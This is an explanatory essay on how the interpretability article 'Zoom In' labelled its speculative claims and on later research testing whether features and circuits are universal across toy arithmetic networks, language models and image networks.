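# How "Zoom In" separated speculation from evidence, and whether the practice spread

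## What did "Zoom In" claim, and how did it mark what was speculation?

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks work inside. A neural network is a program with many adjustable values, which a training procedure changes until the program performs a task well, such as naming the object in a photograph. Engineers do not write out its behavior line by line. Anyone who has the finished network can look up every value in it, but not what the values mean, and researchers have long disagreed about how much of a network a person could understand.

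In March 2020, six researchers at the AI company OpenAI took an optimistic position on this in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues). They proposed studying networks as biologists study cells, one small part at a time. They made three general claims about what such study would find, called them "deliberately speculative", and set out what evidence they had for each. They said the least evidence supported the third claim, universality, which is that analogous internal parts form in different networks and tasks.

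A label is an explicit statement that a claim is conjecture and not a finding. Readers are less likely to overlook a label than a hedge, which is a word such as "may" or "suggests" that weakens a single sentence.

"Zoom In" appeared in Distill, an online machine learning journal that often published interactive diagrams. Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and Y Combinator Research founded the journal in March 2017, according to the encyclopedia entry *Distill (journal)*. Chris Olah and Shan Carter, two of the essay's authors, were among the journal's three editors-in-chief.

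### Neurons, features and circuits

Most of the essay's examples come from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with by Distill's count around 10,000 neurons. A neuron is a unit that outputs one number, its activation. The network computes that number from the activations a₁, a₂ and so on of neurons in the previous layer. It multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero:

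activation = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …)

The earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Training adjusts these weights.

A feature is a property of the input that a network detects. Sometimes a single neuron represents it, and sometimes a weighted combination of neurons, which Olah and colleagues call a direction, does. Their main example is a family of curve detectors in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each neuron responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels at one orientation, and together the neurons cover all orientations.

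A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. For example, each simpler curve detector connects to a full curve detector through a 5×5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. When the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve. The full detector fires when simpler detectors respond to matching pieces all along a curve, and simpler detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit it.

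One neuron in a middle layer detects cars, and its weights make it respond most strongly to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no dedicated car neuron. Instead, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and guessed that it lets the network save space by storing both features in the same neurons, since cars and dogs seldom appear together. Superposition is also a serious obstacle to their research program. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings connects to another with five, a single weight represents 25 connections that researchers can't consider separately.

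### The three claims and the Schwann comparison

"Zoom In" makes three claims about neural networks. The first is that "features are the fundamental unit of neural networks," that they correspond to directions, and that people can rigorously study and understand them. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also rigorously study and understand. The third is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Olah and colleagues meant all three both as empirical claims about what networks are like and as normative claims about how it is useful to understand them.

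"Zoom In" took the format of its claims from Theodor Schwann, the German physiologist who helped found cell theory in 1839. In the textbook summary it reprints, Schwann claimed that the cell is the basic unit of living things, that it is both a distinct entity and a building block, and that cells form freely out of fluid, much as crystals do. Biologists kept the first two claims, but the third, "Zoom In" says, "turned out to be horribly wrong". It gives as its reason for copying him that there is a lot of value in stating a strong version of something one may believe, even if it might be false. It adds little in defense of this beyond noting that its own claims, if true, could be the basis of a new field. An obvious further argument is that other people can test a strong claim more easily than a heavily qualified one, which is hard to contradict.

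Schwann, like "Zoom In", labeled his conjectures. In *Microscopical Researches into the Accordance in the Structure and Growth of Animals and Plants*, he promised "a marked separation between theory and observation". He wrote that a hypothesis does no harm so long as people know how far they can rely on it and on what grounds. He then proposed that organisms are aggregates of crystals, "merely as an hypothesis, which may serve as a guide for new investigations".

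But Schwann reported the formation of cells as something observed. He wrote that a small corpuscle appears first, then a nucleus forms around it and a cell around the nucleus. He had adopted this account from the botanist Schleiden, and an EBSCO reference article calls it "completely wrong". So the famous third claim combines a conjecture about crystals, which Schwann labeled, with a mistaken account of cell formation, which he did not label because he did not doubt it.

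### How much evidence stood behind each claim

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the curve detectors detect curves. When they started from random input and adjusted it to make a neuron fire as strongly as possible, they got a picture of curves. The photographs that fired the neuron most strongly in ImageNet, the large image collection on which InceptionV1 was trained, also contained curves at the expected angle. Artificial drawings of curves fired the neurons as expected, while straight lines and sharp corners did not fire them strongly. When the researchers rotated an image, one detector gradually stopped firing as the next in the family started. The other three arguments rest on circuits. A curve-detecting algorithm can be read from the incoming weights. The neurons that use the detectors' output, such as circle detectors, plausibly need curves. Finally, when the researchers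 set all the weights by hand according to their understanding, the artificial version closely mimicked the original.

This is good evidence about one family of neurons, and "Zoom In" was exact about its limits. It did not rule out that some rare second kind of image also fires the neurons, and it acknowledged many small weights whose role the authors did not understand. The evidence supports claim one much less strongly. "Zoom In" also examined a detector of boundaries between fine and coarse texture (the "high-low frequency" detector) and a dog-head detector, but all three features come from a single network. The claim that neurons are typically understandable rests on the authors' report of thousands of hours spent looking at them. They did not say how many neurons they had tried to explain or how many they had failed to explain.

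For its second claim, "Zoom In" described three circuits, for curves, dog heads and cars. In the dog-head circuit, separate pathways handle heads facing left and heads facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other, and later neurons combine them. "Zoom In" also proposed that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changes when its weights are edited, but it left that test of the dog-head circuit to a future article.

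| Claim | Evidence in the essay | The authors' own assessment | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Seven arguments for curve detectors, two further worked examples, all in InceptionV1 | "Quite strong" for curve detectors; the research community disagrees about the general claim | For a given neuron, a second, unrelated kind of image that fires it strongly |
| Circuits | Three circuits read off the weights of InceptionV1 | "Very much falsifiable" | For a given circuit, a wrong prediction about the effect of editing weights |
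| Universality | Two feature families seen in several vision networks | "Anecdotal" | A finding that the shared low-level features are the exception |

The evidence for universality consists mainly of pictures. "Zoom In" shows curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors from four image networks: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. Olah and colleagues had also seen a couple of low-level features in other networks, including some trained on Places365, a collection of scenes, instead of ImageNet. They said they had not yet invested enough in comparing networks to give confident answers. They did not point out one gap: the claim covers both features and circuits, but these observations concern only features, and the "tasks" are two kinds of image classification.

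### Why correlated neurons did not settle the matter

Better evidence seemed to exist already. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, had trained four copies of a network modeled on AlexNet, identical except for the seed, the number that fixes the random starting point of a training run. The four ended up almost equally accurate, at between 58.65% and 58.84%. The researchers then ran the same validation images through all of them and computed, for a neuron i in one network and a neuron j in another, the correlation of their activations:

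c = E[(Xᵢ − μᵢ)(Xⱼ − μⱼ)] / (σᵢσⱼ)

Here X is a neuron's activation on an image, μ is its average and σ is its standard deviation. A value of 1 means that the two neurons' activations rise and fall together perfectly. Li and colleagues paired each neuron with its best match in the other network. In the first layer, the correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. Many neurons had a near-perfect match, but for others no single neuron matched.

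Olah and colleagues called such work "highly suggestive" but declined to treat it as proof, because two neurons can be highly correlated and still detect different things. Suppose one network has a neuron that detects fur texture and another has a sophisticated detector of dog bodies. Photographs of dogs would activate both neurons and most other photographs would activate neither, so their correlation would be high. Only unusual images, such as a photograph of a fur rug, would activate one but not the other. Li and colleagues had repeated their matching with mutual information, a more general measure of statistical dependence, and got similar pairs. This does not solve the problem, because it uses the same photographs.

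"Zoom In" therefore set a stricter standard of evidence. Researchers would first have to characterize several features closely and show that those same features, not just correlated ones, form in many networks. For circuits, they would have to find matching features across several layers and show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each network. The essay also said it would be "extremely strong evidence" if an artificial network predicted a feature unknown in biology and neuroscientists then found it in a brain. Its candidate was high-low frequency detectors, which researchers later looked for in mice.

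"Zoom In" was unevenly cautious, though. It offered an alternative explanation for the matches in the earlier work but did not mention the mismatches, although Li and colleagues had reported in their abstract that networks do not learn some features consistently. This was the most direct evidence available in 2020 against a strong reading of universality. It was not decisive, since a feature with no matching neuron in another network may be spread over several neurons there, but a section on the paper's weakest claim should still have mentioned it.

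Olah and colleagues thought their research program would have to change, but would survive, if universality were false. If the claim were true in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and use it on network after network. If it were mostly false, they would have to focus on a few socially important models and hope that companies stopped replacing them every year. "Zoom In" also allowed for cases in between, where only some lessons carry over from one network to another. Later researchers divided this range into strong and weak universality.

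### Where the practice came from

Lipton and Steinhardt had already criticized unmarked speculation in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), which listed the failure to distinguish explanation from speculation as the first of four bad habits. Their main example was batch normalization, a widely used technique that rescales activations during training. The paper that introduced it attributed its success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", roughly the drift in each layer's inputs while earlier layers are still changing. According to Lipton and Steinhardt, the paper presented this explanation as technical fact from the abstract onward but never specified how to measure the drift, which left the explanation too vague to be true or false. Another paper had already called internal covariate shift a "well-known" problem by the time later work suggested that the explanation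 was wrong.

For contrast, Lipton and Steinhardt praised the paper on dropout, a method that switches off random neurons during training. The paper included long speculation about a likeness to sexual reproduction, but kept all of it in a section headed "Motivation", so nobody could mistake it for a result. This was an easy case, because whether dropout works doesn't depend on the analogy. Lipton and Steinhardt admitted that in their own earlier papers they had been reluctant to label speculation when it was a core part of the argument. "Zoom In" took on this harder case by labeling its central claims as speculation.

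Distill, the journal that published "Zoom In", gave its reviewers a worksheet that asks them to score from 1 to 5 how well an article supports its claims. Under that question, Distill added that it welcomes "thoughtful conjecture as long as it is clearly presented as such". Distill thanks eight people for feedback on the worksheet, and four of them, Olah, Ludwig Schubert, Carter and Gabriel Goh, are among the essay's six authors. The essay and the worksheet are therefore hardly independent evidence of a norm in the wider field.

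The essay opened a "thread", a format that Distill devised for short articles and commentary on one narrow topic. Distill (2018) had worried in an editorial that its high standards might lead researchers to withhold early results, and the thread was in some sense a response. Distill told readers to regard everything in it as "early stage exploratory research", which added a second label to the essay's own. The rules for inclusion were also looser than for ordinary articles. Earlier contributors decided what to include, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if those contributors disagreed.

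In July 2021 Distill (2021) announced a hiatus, which its submissions page now describes as indefinite. Its volunteer editors wrote about burnout, early articles that had each taken more than 50 hours of their help, and complaints that the journal published too many articles by its own editors. They advised authors to publish their work themselves. Authors who do this have no reviewer with a worksheet, so they decide whether to mark their conjectures.

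### The essay by its own standard

Olah and colleagues wanted interpretability research to make falsifiable claims, as a natural science would. Their statements about particular neurons and circuits are falsifiable, but their three general claims are much harder to falsify.

No observation could refute the claim that features "can be rigorously studied and understood", because it specifies no deadline and no proportion. If a team fails to understand some neuron after a year, a defender can answer that the team needs another year. An easy way to make the claim testable would be to predict that independent researchers will agree on what most of a hundred randomly chosen neurons detect. The claim that features are the "fundamental unit" is even harder to test. The essay's glossary defines a feature as any scalar function of the input, and in practice as a direction. Every network trivially has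 features by that definition, so the substance of the claim depends on what "meaningful" means. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use "feature" sometimes for a component of the network and sometimes for the property of the input that it represents. They also question whether a network has one correct breakdown into parts. Framing the claims as both empirical and normative makes them harder still to refute, since someone who loses the empirical argument can still maintain that features are a useful way to look at networks.

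The universality claim is easier to test, because one can compare the features of two networks. But "Zoom In" does not specify how many networks must share a feature, or how similar two features must be to count as analogous. Its wording is compatible with both "all networks share all features" and "some networks share some features", and a single mismatch would refute only the first.

In an early critique, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Facebook researchers Leavitt and Morcos (2020) listed the essay among works that make claims "based solely on visualization or qualitative properties". They were right that visualization can mislead, since a neuron may respond to images of random static even though a search for its ideal input returns a plain gray square. The charge is unfair to the curve-detector work, which also used artificial stimuli and a hand-built circuit, but it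 fits the evidence for universality almost exactly. The essay also gives almost no quantities, which Leavitt and Morcos wanted in place of chosen examples. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that different circuits can produce the same input-output behavior, so the hand-built circuit's success does not by itself prove that the original works in the same way. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) credits this style of research with hypotheses that are "weakly to moderately falsifiable".

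Readers in the AI safety community raised other doubts when the essay came out, although many welcomed it for offering specific claims to build on. One worry was that researchers would learn to tell convincing stories about 95% of a network's weights while whatever was dangerous lay in the other 5%. A reply proposed a sharper test than any in the essay, which was to rebuild the network from the understood 95% alone and measure how much worse it performed. A large drop would mean that the understanding was not worth much. Another reader thought that the success of residual networks, in which each layer makes a small change to a running signal, was evidence against the essay's picture of parts assembled into larger parts. The essay does show curve detectors in one residual network, ResNetV2-50, but this answers the objection only for early layers, where it was weakest.

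"Zoom In" puts the label "deliberately speculative" directly under its three claims and applies it to all of them equally, although one has seven arguments behind its best example and another has a handful of pictures. The essay grades the claims later, in separate discussions, and the word "anecdotal" appears only near the end. Soon after that, Olah and colleagues write that they suspect universality is "likely true", which is a lot of confidence to draw from two families of low-level features. Someone who reads the whole essay can weigh all this, but the claims are short declarative sentences in the present tense, without a "may", so anyone who copies out only the third one omits every warning.

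## Did universality hold in small networks that can be fully worked out?

"Zoom In" proposed testing universality by looking for the same features and weights in several networks. This is slow in image networks and much easier in small networks trained on arithmetic. The arithmetic task has an exact mathematical description, and researchers can run the network on every possible input, so they have some hope of recovering the whole algorithm. They can then compare how two networks reach their answers, rather than whether their neurons respond to the same photographs.

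Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine elements of finite groups. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set and obeys a few rules, including that every element has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers 0 to 4 form a group under addition mod 5, which keeps only the remainder after division by 5, so 2 + 4 = 1. Another group, S5, consists of the 120 ways to reorder five objects, and combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. The network receives two elements, a and b, and scores every possible answer c. Its answer is the c with the highest score.

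The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues proposed relies on what mathematicians call a representation. A representation ρ assigns a square matrix to each element, in such a way that multiplying the matrices mirrors combining the elements. Every finite group has a finite list of irreducible representations, which do not break down into smaller ones. The network, on this account, works in three steps:

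1. It converts a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. It multiplies them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. For each answer c, it multiplies the result by the matrix for the inverse of c and adds up the diagonal entries, a sum called the trace: score(c) = tr ρ(abc⁻¹).

The trace is largest for the identity matrix, which appears when c = ab. A network can use one representation or add up the scores from several.

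### Adding 2 and 4

For addition mod 5 the matrices are rotations. Representation k turns the number x into a rotation by 2πkx/5, and the score becomes 2cos(2πk(a+b−c)/5). Suppose that one network uses k = 1, another uses k = 2, and both receive a = 2 and b = 4:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | 0.618 | 2 | 0.618 | −1.618 | −1.618 |
| Score with k = 2 | −1.618 | 2 | −1.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
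| Sum of both | −1 | 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Both networks correctly answer 1 by the same principle, but their circuits differ. The first arranges the numbers around a circle in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and the second in the order 0, 3, 1, 4, 2, so they have different weights and rank different wrong answers second. A network that uses both representations separates the right answer from the rest by a wider margin.

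### The evidence from S5

Chughtai and colleagues closely examined one network trained on S5, which had a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. They gave four lines of evidence that it followed the three steps.

The researchers first examined the network's output scores and found that two of the group's representations, called sign and standard, explain 84.8% of the variance. (Sign is a single number, 1 or −1, which records whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps. Standard uses 4×4 matrices.) When they kept only this part of the scores, the network's loss, a measure of its error, fell by 70%, so the rest was apparently noise. They also found that almost all the variance in the weights that read in a and b lies in the same two representations, as does about 94% of the variance in the weights that produce the scores.

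Third, the neurons fell into separate groups: 7 for sign, 119 for standard and 2 that never fired. The researchers could recover the matrices ρ(ab) from the neurons' activations almost exactly. Finally, they deleted parts of the computation. Removing the standard version of ρ(ab) raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than random guessing (about 4.8). Removing the parts the algorithm does not need did no harm.

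The evidence is weakest for the algorithm's second step, computing the product ρ(ab) from ρ(a) and ρ(b). In the neurons for the standard representation, ρ(ab) accounts for only 11.3% of the variance, while ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately account for 76.7%. The deletions show that the ρ(ab) part is still the one that matters. But for anything larger than the one-number sign representation, Chughtai and colleagues showed that the product is present, not how the neurons compute it.

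They then repeated the analysis, in a more automated form, on seven groups, with two architectures and four seeds for each combination. The architectures were the simple network above and a transformer, the design behind today's language models. By their measures, every network used the algorithm, but the networks differed in which representations they learned. Across 50 seeds on S5, most networks learned sign and standard, but some learned others, and the number of representations also varied. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than the simple networks, although they had more adjustable values.

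To describe this result, Chughtai and colleagues distinguished two versions of the universality claim. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all networks trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that networks follow shared principles, but that each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. They reported "compelling evidence for weak universality, but against strong universality". Their case against strong universality is more secure than their case for weak universality, because a few mismatched seeds are enough to refute the strong claim and they had plenty. Their argument for the weak claim requires the proposed algorithm to correctly describe every network, but they had closely examined only one.

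### One algorithm for addition or two?

For modular addition, the three steps reduce to a method that *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the Clock, which places a and b on a circle and adds their angles. This requires multiplying coordinates, which a transformer can do with attention, the mechanism that sets how much each input contributes. When Zhong and colleagues fixed attention at a constant value, they found a second method, the Pizza. It takes the midpoint between a and b, which lies inside the circle, and works out which pair of opposite slices of the circle contains it.

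The Pizza's scores are the Clock's scores multiplied by |cos(πk(a−b)/p)|, where p is the modulus. In the example above, with k = 1, the factor is 0.309, so the right answer to 2 + 4 scores 0.618 instead of the Clock's 2. For 3 + 3, which also makes 1, the factor is 1, so the score stays at 2. A Pizza network gives the right answer a lower score when a and b are far apart on its circle, and it compensates by using several circles. On a circle with k = 2, for example, the factor for 2 + 4 is 0.809.

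Zhong and colleagues studied addition mod 59. When they isolated one circle at a time in their example network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. As they increased attention across training runs, the networks switched rather sharply from Pizza to Clock. This counts against weak universality, because the two methods differ in principle and not just in the choice of k. A more serious problem is that only 34.31% of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles at all, and they left the methods of the others for future study.

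Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, replied that the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm. They grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency and studied each group as one object. In the Pizza network, each group's combined activity forms a flat disc, as one would expect from adding two points on a circle. It forms the same disc in the Clock network, which they downloaded from Zhong and colleagues' published models. They found the same similarity across hundreds of networks they trained themselves.

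The result comes with several conditions:

- It covers only modular addition, and the experiments use only the modulus 59.
- The proof assumes that each first-layer neuron receives the sum of one cosine wave in a and one in b, with the same frequency, and that the shifts of the two waves follow the same distribution. Equal shifts produce the disc. Otherwise the group forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut.
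- The comparison of these shifts across architectures covers only networks with one hidden layer.
- A network that receives a and b side by side, instead of added together, does learn the torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as the same family of shapes, because a linear projection turns the torus into the disc.

Their abstract uses the phrase "the same algorithm", but the heading over their results says "nearly the same", which fits the data better because the two kinds of transformer still show a tiny but statistically detectable difference. The reply seriously weakens the idea that Clock networks add the angles before the first layer of neurons. It is less convincing about the computation as a whole, since two networks can start from the same disc and still process it differently. It also doesn't explain the many networks in the 2023 experiments that had no clean circles.

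Five of the same researchers had earlier made a broader claim in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025). They argued that Clock, Pizza and simpler networks all approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. (A number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5 must be 14.) Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of numbers that are close together on its circle, and the network picks the number the sets have in common. In the table above, k = 1 favors 0, 1 and 2, k = 2 favors 1, 3 and 4, and only 1 does well on both.

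### Matrices or cosets?

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) challenged the earlier 2023 paper more directly in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They recreated its setup for S5 and for S6, the reorderings of six objects, and found a different algorithm that multiplies no matrices except in the trivial case of sign.

Their account relies on subgroups, which are smaller groups inside a group, and cosets, which are the sets formed by combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed element. For instance, the reorderings that send object 1 to position 5 form a coset in S5. A typical neuron adds a number that depends on a to a number that depends on b, and the two cancel exactly when the combined reordering belongs to a particular coset. If the neuron fires, the combined reordering is not in that coset. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pairing of object and position, are enough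 to identify any of the 120 reorderings.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6. For over 99% of the neurons, sorting the inputs by the cosets of some subgroup made the neuron's activity more predictable, usually almost perfectly so. When they deleted the neurons that did not fit this pattern, 126 of the 128 S5 networks lost no accuracy. When they made negative totals positive instead of setting them to zero, the networks' loss went down. This makes sense if all that matters is whether a neuron's total is zero, but there is no reason to expect it under the matrix algorithm.

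They also reviewed the four lines of evidence and found no trace of stored matrices or matrix multiplication, except for the sign representation. The scores did match the representations, but the researchers proved that the same match would arise in a network that counts the cosets that ab and c share. So the 84.8% figure can't be used to tell which of the two algorithms the network uses. "Zoom In" raised the same problem for features, where it is hard to tell a fur detector from a dog detector.

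Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both sides had described individual neurons correctly but neither had explained how the neurons work together. In their account, each large circuit contains a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices only rearrange. For the standard representation of S5, there are five. Neurons built from these vectors automatically show both the pattern that Chughtai and colleagues saw and the cosets.

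Wu and colleagues also used a harder test. They turned each explanation into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input, reasoning that a good explanation should provide such a shortcut. Across 100 networks trained on S5, the coset explanation gave no guarantee for any network. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks but gave no guarantee for roughly half, and they claimed to understand only about half of the networks. They added that a failed guarantee is weak evidence against an explanation, since turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices that may be too pessimistic. But they also repeated the coset paper's interventions on a network where the coset explanation could not hold and got similar results, so those interventions are weak evidence for that explanation.

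The account by Wu and colleagues also makes the choice of representations look less arbitrary. Chughtai and colleagues had been puzzled that networks tend to learn the standard representation of S5 rather than another with matrices of the same size. According to Wu and colleagues, the smallest circuit needs 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other.

The case against strong universality still stands, because nobody disputes that different seeds lead to different representations. Weak universality now has less support. The algorithm proposed as the shared principle is at best incomplete, and its most thoroughly checked replacement covers about half of 100 networks that differ only in their seeds. All 100 do share the two patterns in their individual neurons, which is a real regularity but much less than a shared algorithm.

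### How alike is "analogous"?

Much of this disagreement is about what should count as an "analogous" circuit, which "Zoom In" had left open. The networks with k = 1 and k = 2 have different weights, but doubling every number mod 5 turns the first network's circle into the second's, so they are also the same network with the numbers renamed. McCracken and colleagues use this kind of renaming to compare neurons of different frequencies. Renaming has limits, since it cannot turn the sign representation of S5 into the standard one.

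Whether networks count as having learned the same circuit also depends on how the circuit is explained. Stander and colleagues found that circuits for one subgroup of S5 line up with one representation in some training runs and with another in others, yet behave identically. These count as two circuits if classified by representation, but as one if classified by coset.

Whether universality holds also depends on whether one compares neurons or whole networks. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that each neuron almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation (together with its mirror image, if it has one), and that the neuron's random starting values determine which. The proof concerns a two-layer network that squares its neurons' inputs, trains on every pair of elements and keeps its scores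 small at first. For groups in which order does not matter, every representation except the trivial one is equally likely if all are of the same type, as they are for addition modulo an odd number. A wide enough network of this kind will therefore learn all of them. Networks trained from two different seeds would then differ neuron by neuron but contain the same full set of features, which is close to strong universality. The networks of Chughtai and colleagues each learned only a few representations, so different seeds could produce different sets.

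Looser standards make universality easier to find but less useful. The list of a group's irreducible representations is a good compromise because it is short and known in advance. Chughtai and colleagues compared it to the "periodic table" that "Zoom In" had hoped for. A researcher with the list can check a new network against it quickly, even without knowing which entries will turn up. The Chinese Remainder account covers more kinds of network, but someone who knows only that a network combines partial clues about the answer still has to identify them.

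## Did universality hold in large models and in brains?

Language models don't have a short, known list of possible features, as small arithmetic networks do, so researchers first have to decide which parts of two models to compare. They began with single neurons, as "Zoom In" mostly had. They then moved to features found by sparse autoencoders, and later to whole sets of directions, because work on language models had changed their view of what a feature is.

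### Why researchers stopped comparing neurons

Olah and colleagues had hoped to "unfold" neurons with several unrelated meanings into pure features. Such neurons turned out to be common in language models too.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. Suppose a network must store three features in two numbers, which may be negative. It can give each feature its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each number by the matching coordinate of that feature's direction, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. If only the first feature is present, the three totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the second and third features read as zero. If the first two features are present together, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement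 works well as long as the features seldom occur together.

Neither of the two numbers stands for a feature. A second network could have all three directions rotated by the same angle, with reading weights adjusted to match, and work equally well. It would have the same features, but its individual numbers could correlate poorly with the first network's. So a low rate of matching neurons is only weak evidence against universality.

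### Neurons

The rate is indeed low. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that differed only in their seeds. They ran all five on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and correlated every neuron in one copy with every neuron in the others. Among tens of thousands of candidates some will correlate by chance, so the researchers subtracted a baseline, the best correlation with random mixtures of neurons from the same layer:

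excess correlation = average over the other copies of (best match among neurons − best match among random mixtures)

They called a neuron universal if this excess was above 0.5, a threshold they acknowledged had no principled basis. About 1.3% of neurons passed in the medium-sized GPT-2 (1,253 of 98,304), compared with 4.16% in the small GPT-2 and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, from a family of open models built for research. These were the most favorable conditions possible, since the copies shared their design and training data.

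The few universal neurons are unusually easy to interpret. Some respond to a particular letter, one responds when the previous token contains a comma, and one lowers the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050. They are mostly inactive and occasionally very active, as a neuron for a single feature should be. The activity of the other neurons tends to follow a bell curve, as a sum of many unrelated signals would. Both patterns fit superposition well. Gurnee and colleagues still matched neurons by correlation, which "Zoom In" had declined to accept as proof, but they also inspected the matched neurons by hand.

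A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), tracked universal neurons through the training of five GPT-2 models. These neurons appeared early in training, and over 80% of them were still universal at later stages. Removing this small minority of neurons significantly increased the models' error.

### Circuits

"Zoom In" had shown matching features in several image networks but no matching circuits. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) supplied some of the missing evidence. InceptionV1 has fifteen of these detectors in one layer. Their strongest inputs form two clusters, one for fine textures and one for coarse. Each cluster excites the detector on one side of the detector's field of view and inhibits it on the other. The same two clusters, in the same opposed arrangement, also appear in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. This comes close to the test that "Zoom In" had set for circuits,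 though for only one family of simple visual features.

The best-known case in language models is the induction head. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" comes up again, an induction head finds what followed "Ada" the first time and makes the model more likely to predict "Lovelace". It relies on another head in an earlier layer, which marks each word with the word before it, so the two form a small circuit. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found induction heads in every transformer they examined that had at least two layers. Their evidence that these heads drive learning from context was causal in small models but mostly correlational in large ones.

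In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed several circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters (adjustable values). The circuits appeared after similar amounts of training text in models of different sizes. Other heads sometimes took over an individual head's role, but the algorithm stayed the same. This is good evidence for weak universality, though the models are small by current standards.

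Models that behave alike may still work differently inside. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained a transformer with about 104,000 parameters to check sequences of brackets, then trained four more that shared its input and output weights. The five models behaved almost identically. McCann measured the damage from removing each of ten components in the first model and used the results to predict the damage in the others. The correlation between predicted and actual damage was only 0.52 to 0.69, far below the 0.99 threshold McCann had set in advance.

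### Features found by sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is one attempt at the unfolding that "Zoom In" hoped for. It converts a model's activations h into a much longer list of numbers z, of which only a few are above zero, and then tries to rebuild h from them:

z = σ(W₁h + b₁), rebuilt h = W₂z + b₂

Here σ is a function that sets most entries to zero, and training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to make the rebuilt activations accurate. Each column of W₂ is a direction that researchers treat as a feature. They compare two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. A common threshold for a match is 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees.

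The results look contradictory. Lan and colleagues (2024) found that the spaces spanned by these features are similar even across different language models, according to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026). Yet two autoencoders trained on the same model can learn almost entirely different features. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained autoencoders with different seeds on three models of one to two billion parameters, and on versions of those models with some weights deleted. Only 1.1% to 3.9% of features had a match in the autoencoder trained with the other seed.

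One likely reason is too little data. Borobia and colleagues used activations from 1.5 million tokens, whereas a typical autoencoder gets hundreds of millions. Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount and counted how many features matched those of an autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. They used Google's Gemma-2-2B and two kinds of autoencoder, which enforce sparsity in different ways:

| Training tokens | Matches, ReLU type | Matches, BatchTopK type |
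|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

After training on 50 million tokens, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations almost as well as the version trained on 500 million, but more than half of the features still had no match. These figures don't measure agreement between seeds, but they make it plausible that many matches are missing because autoencoders were undertrained.

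Another result from Borobia and colleagues suggests that an autoencoder's features depend heavily on its starting values. When they deleted 20% of the weights of Google's Gemma 3 1B and trained an autoencoder on the damaged model, 73% to 84% of the original features had a match, depending on which weights they deleted. They took the gap between this and the 1.1% to 3.9% match between seeds as evidence that they were measuring real effects of deletion. But they used seed 0 as the reference for these comparisons, so both autoencoders probably started from the same random values. If so, changing the autoencoder's seed altered the features far more than deleting the weights did.

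Universality is a claim about two networks, and this comparison involves only one. Training a second autoencoder on the network doesn't change the network's features. If the two autoencoders produce different features, either at least one of them failed to recover the network's features or the network has no single correct set. The first possibility is a fault in the tool and leaves universality open. It also limits what researchers can conclude when features from two networks don't match, because autoencoders can produce different features even when trained on the same network.

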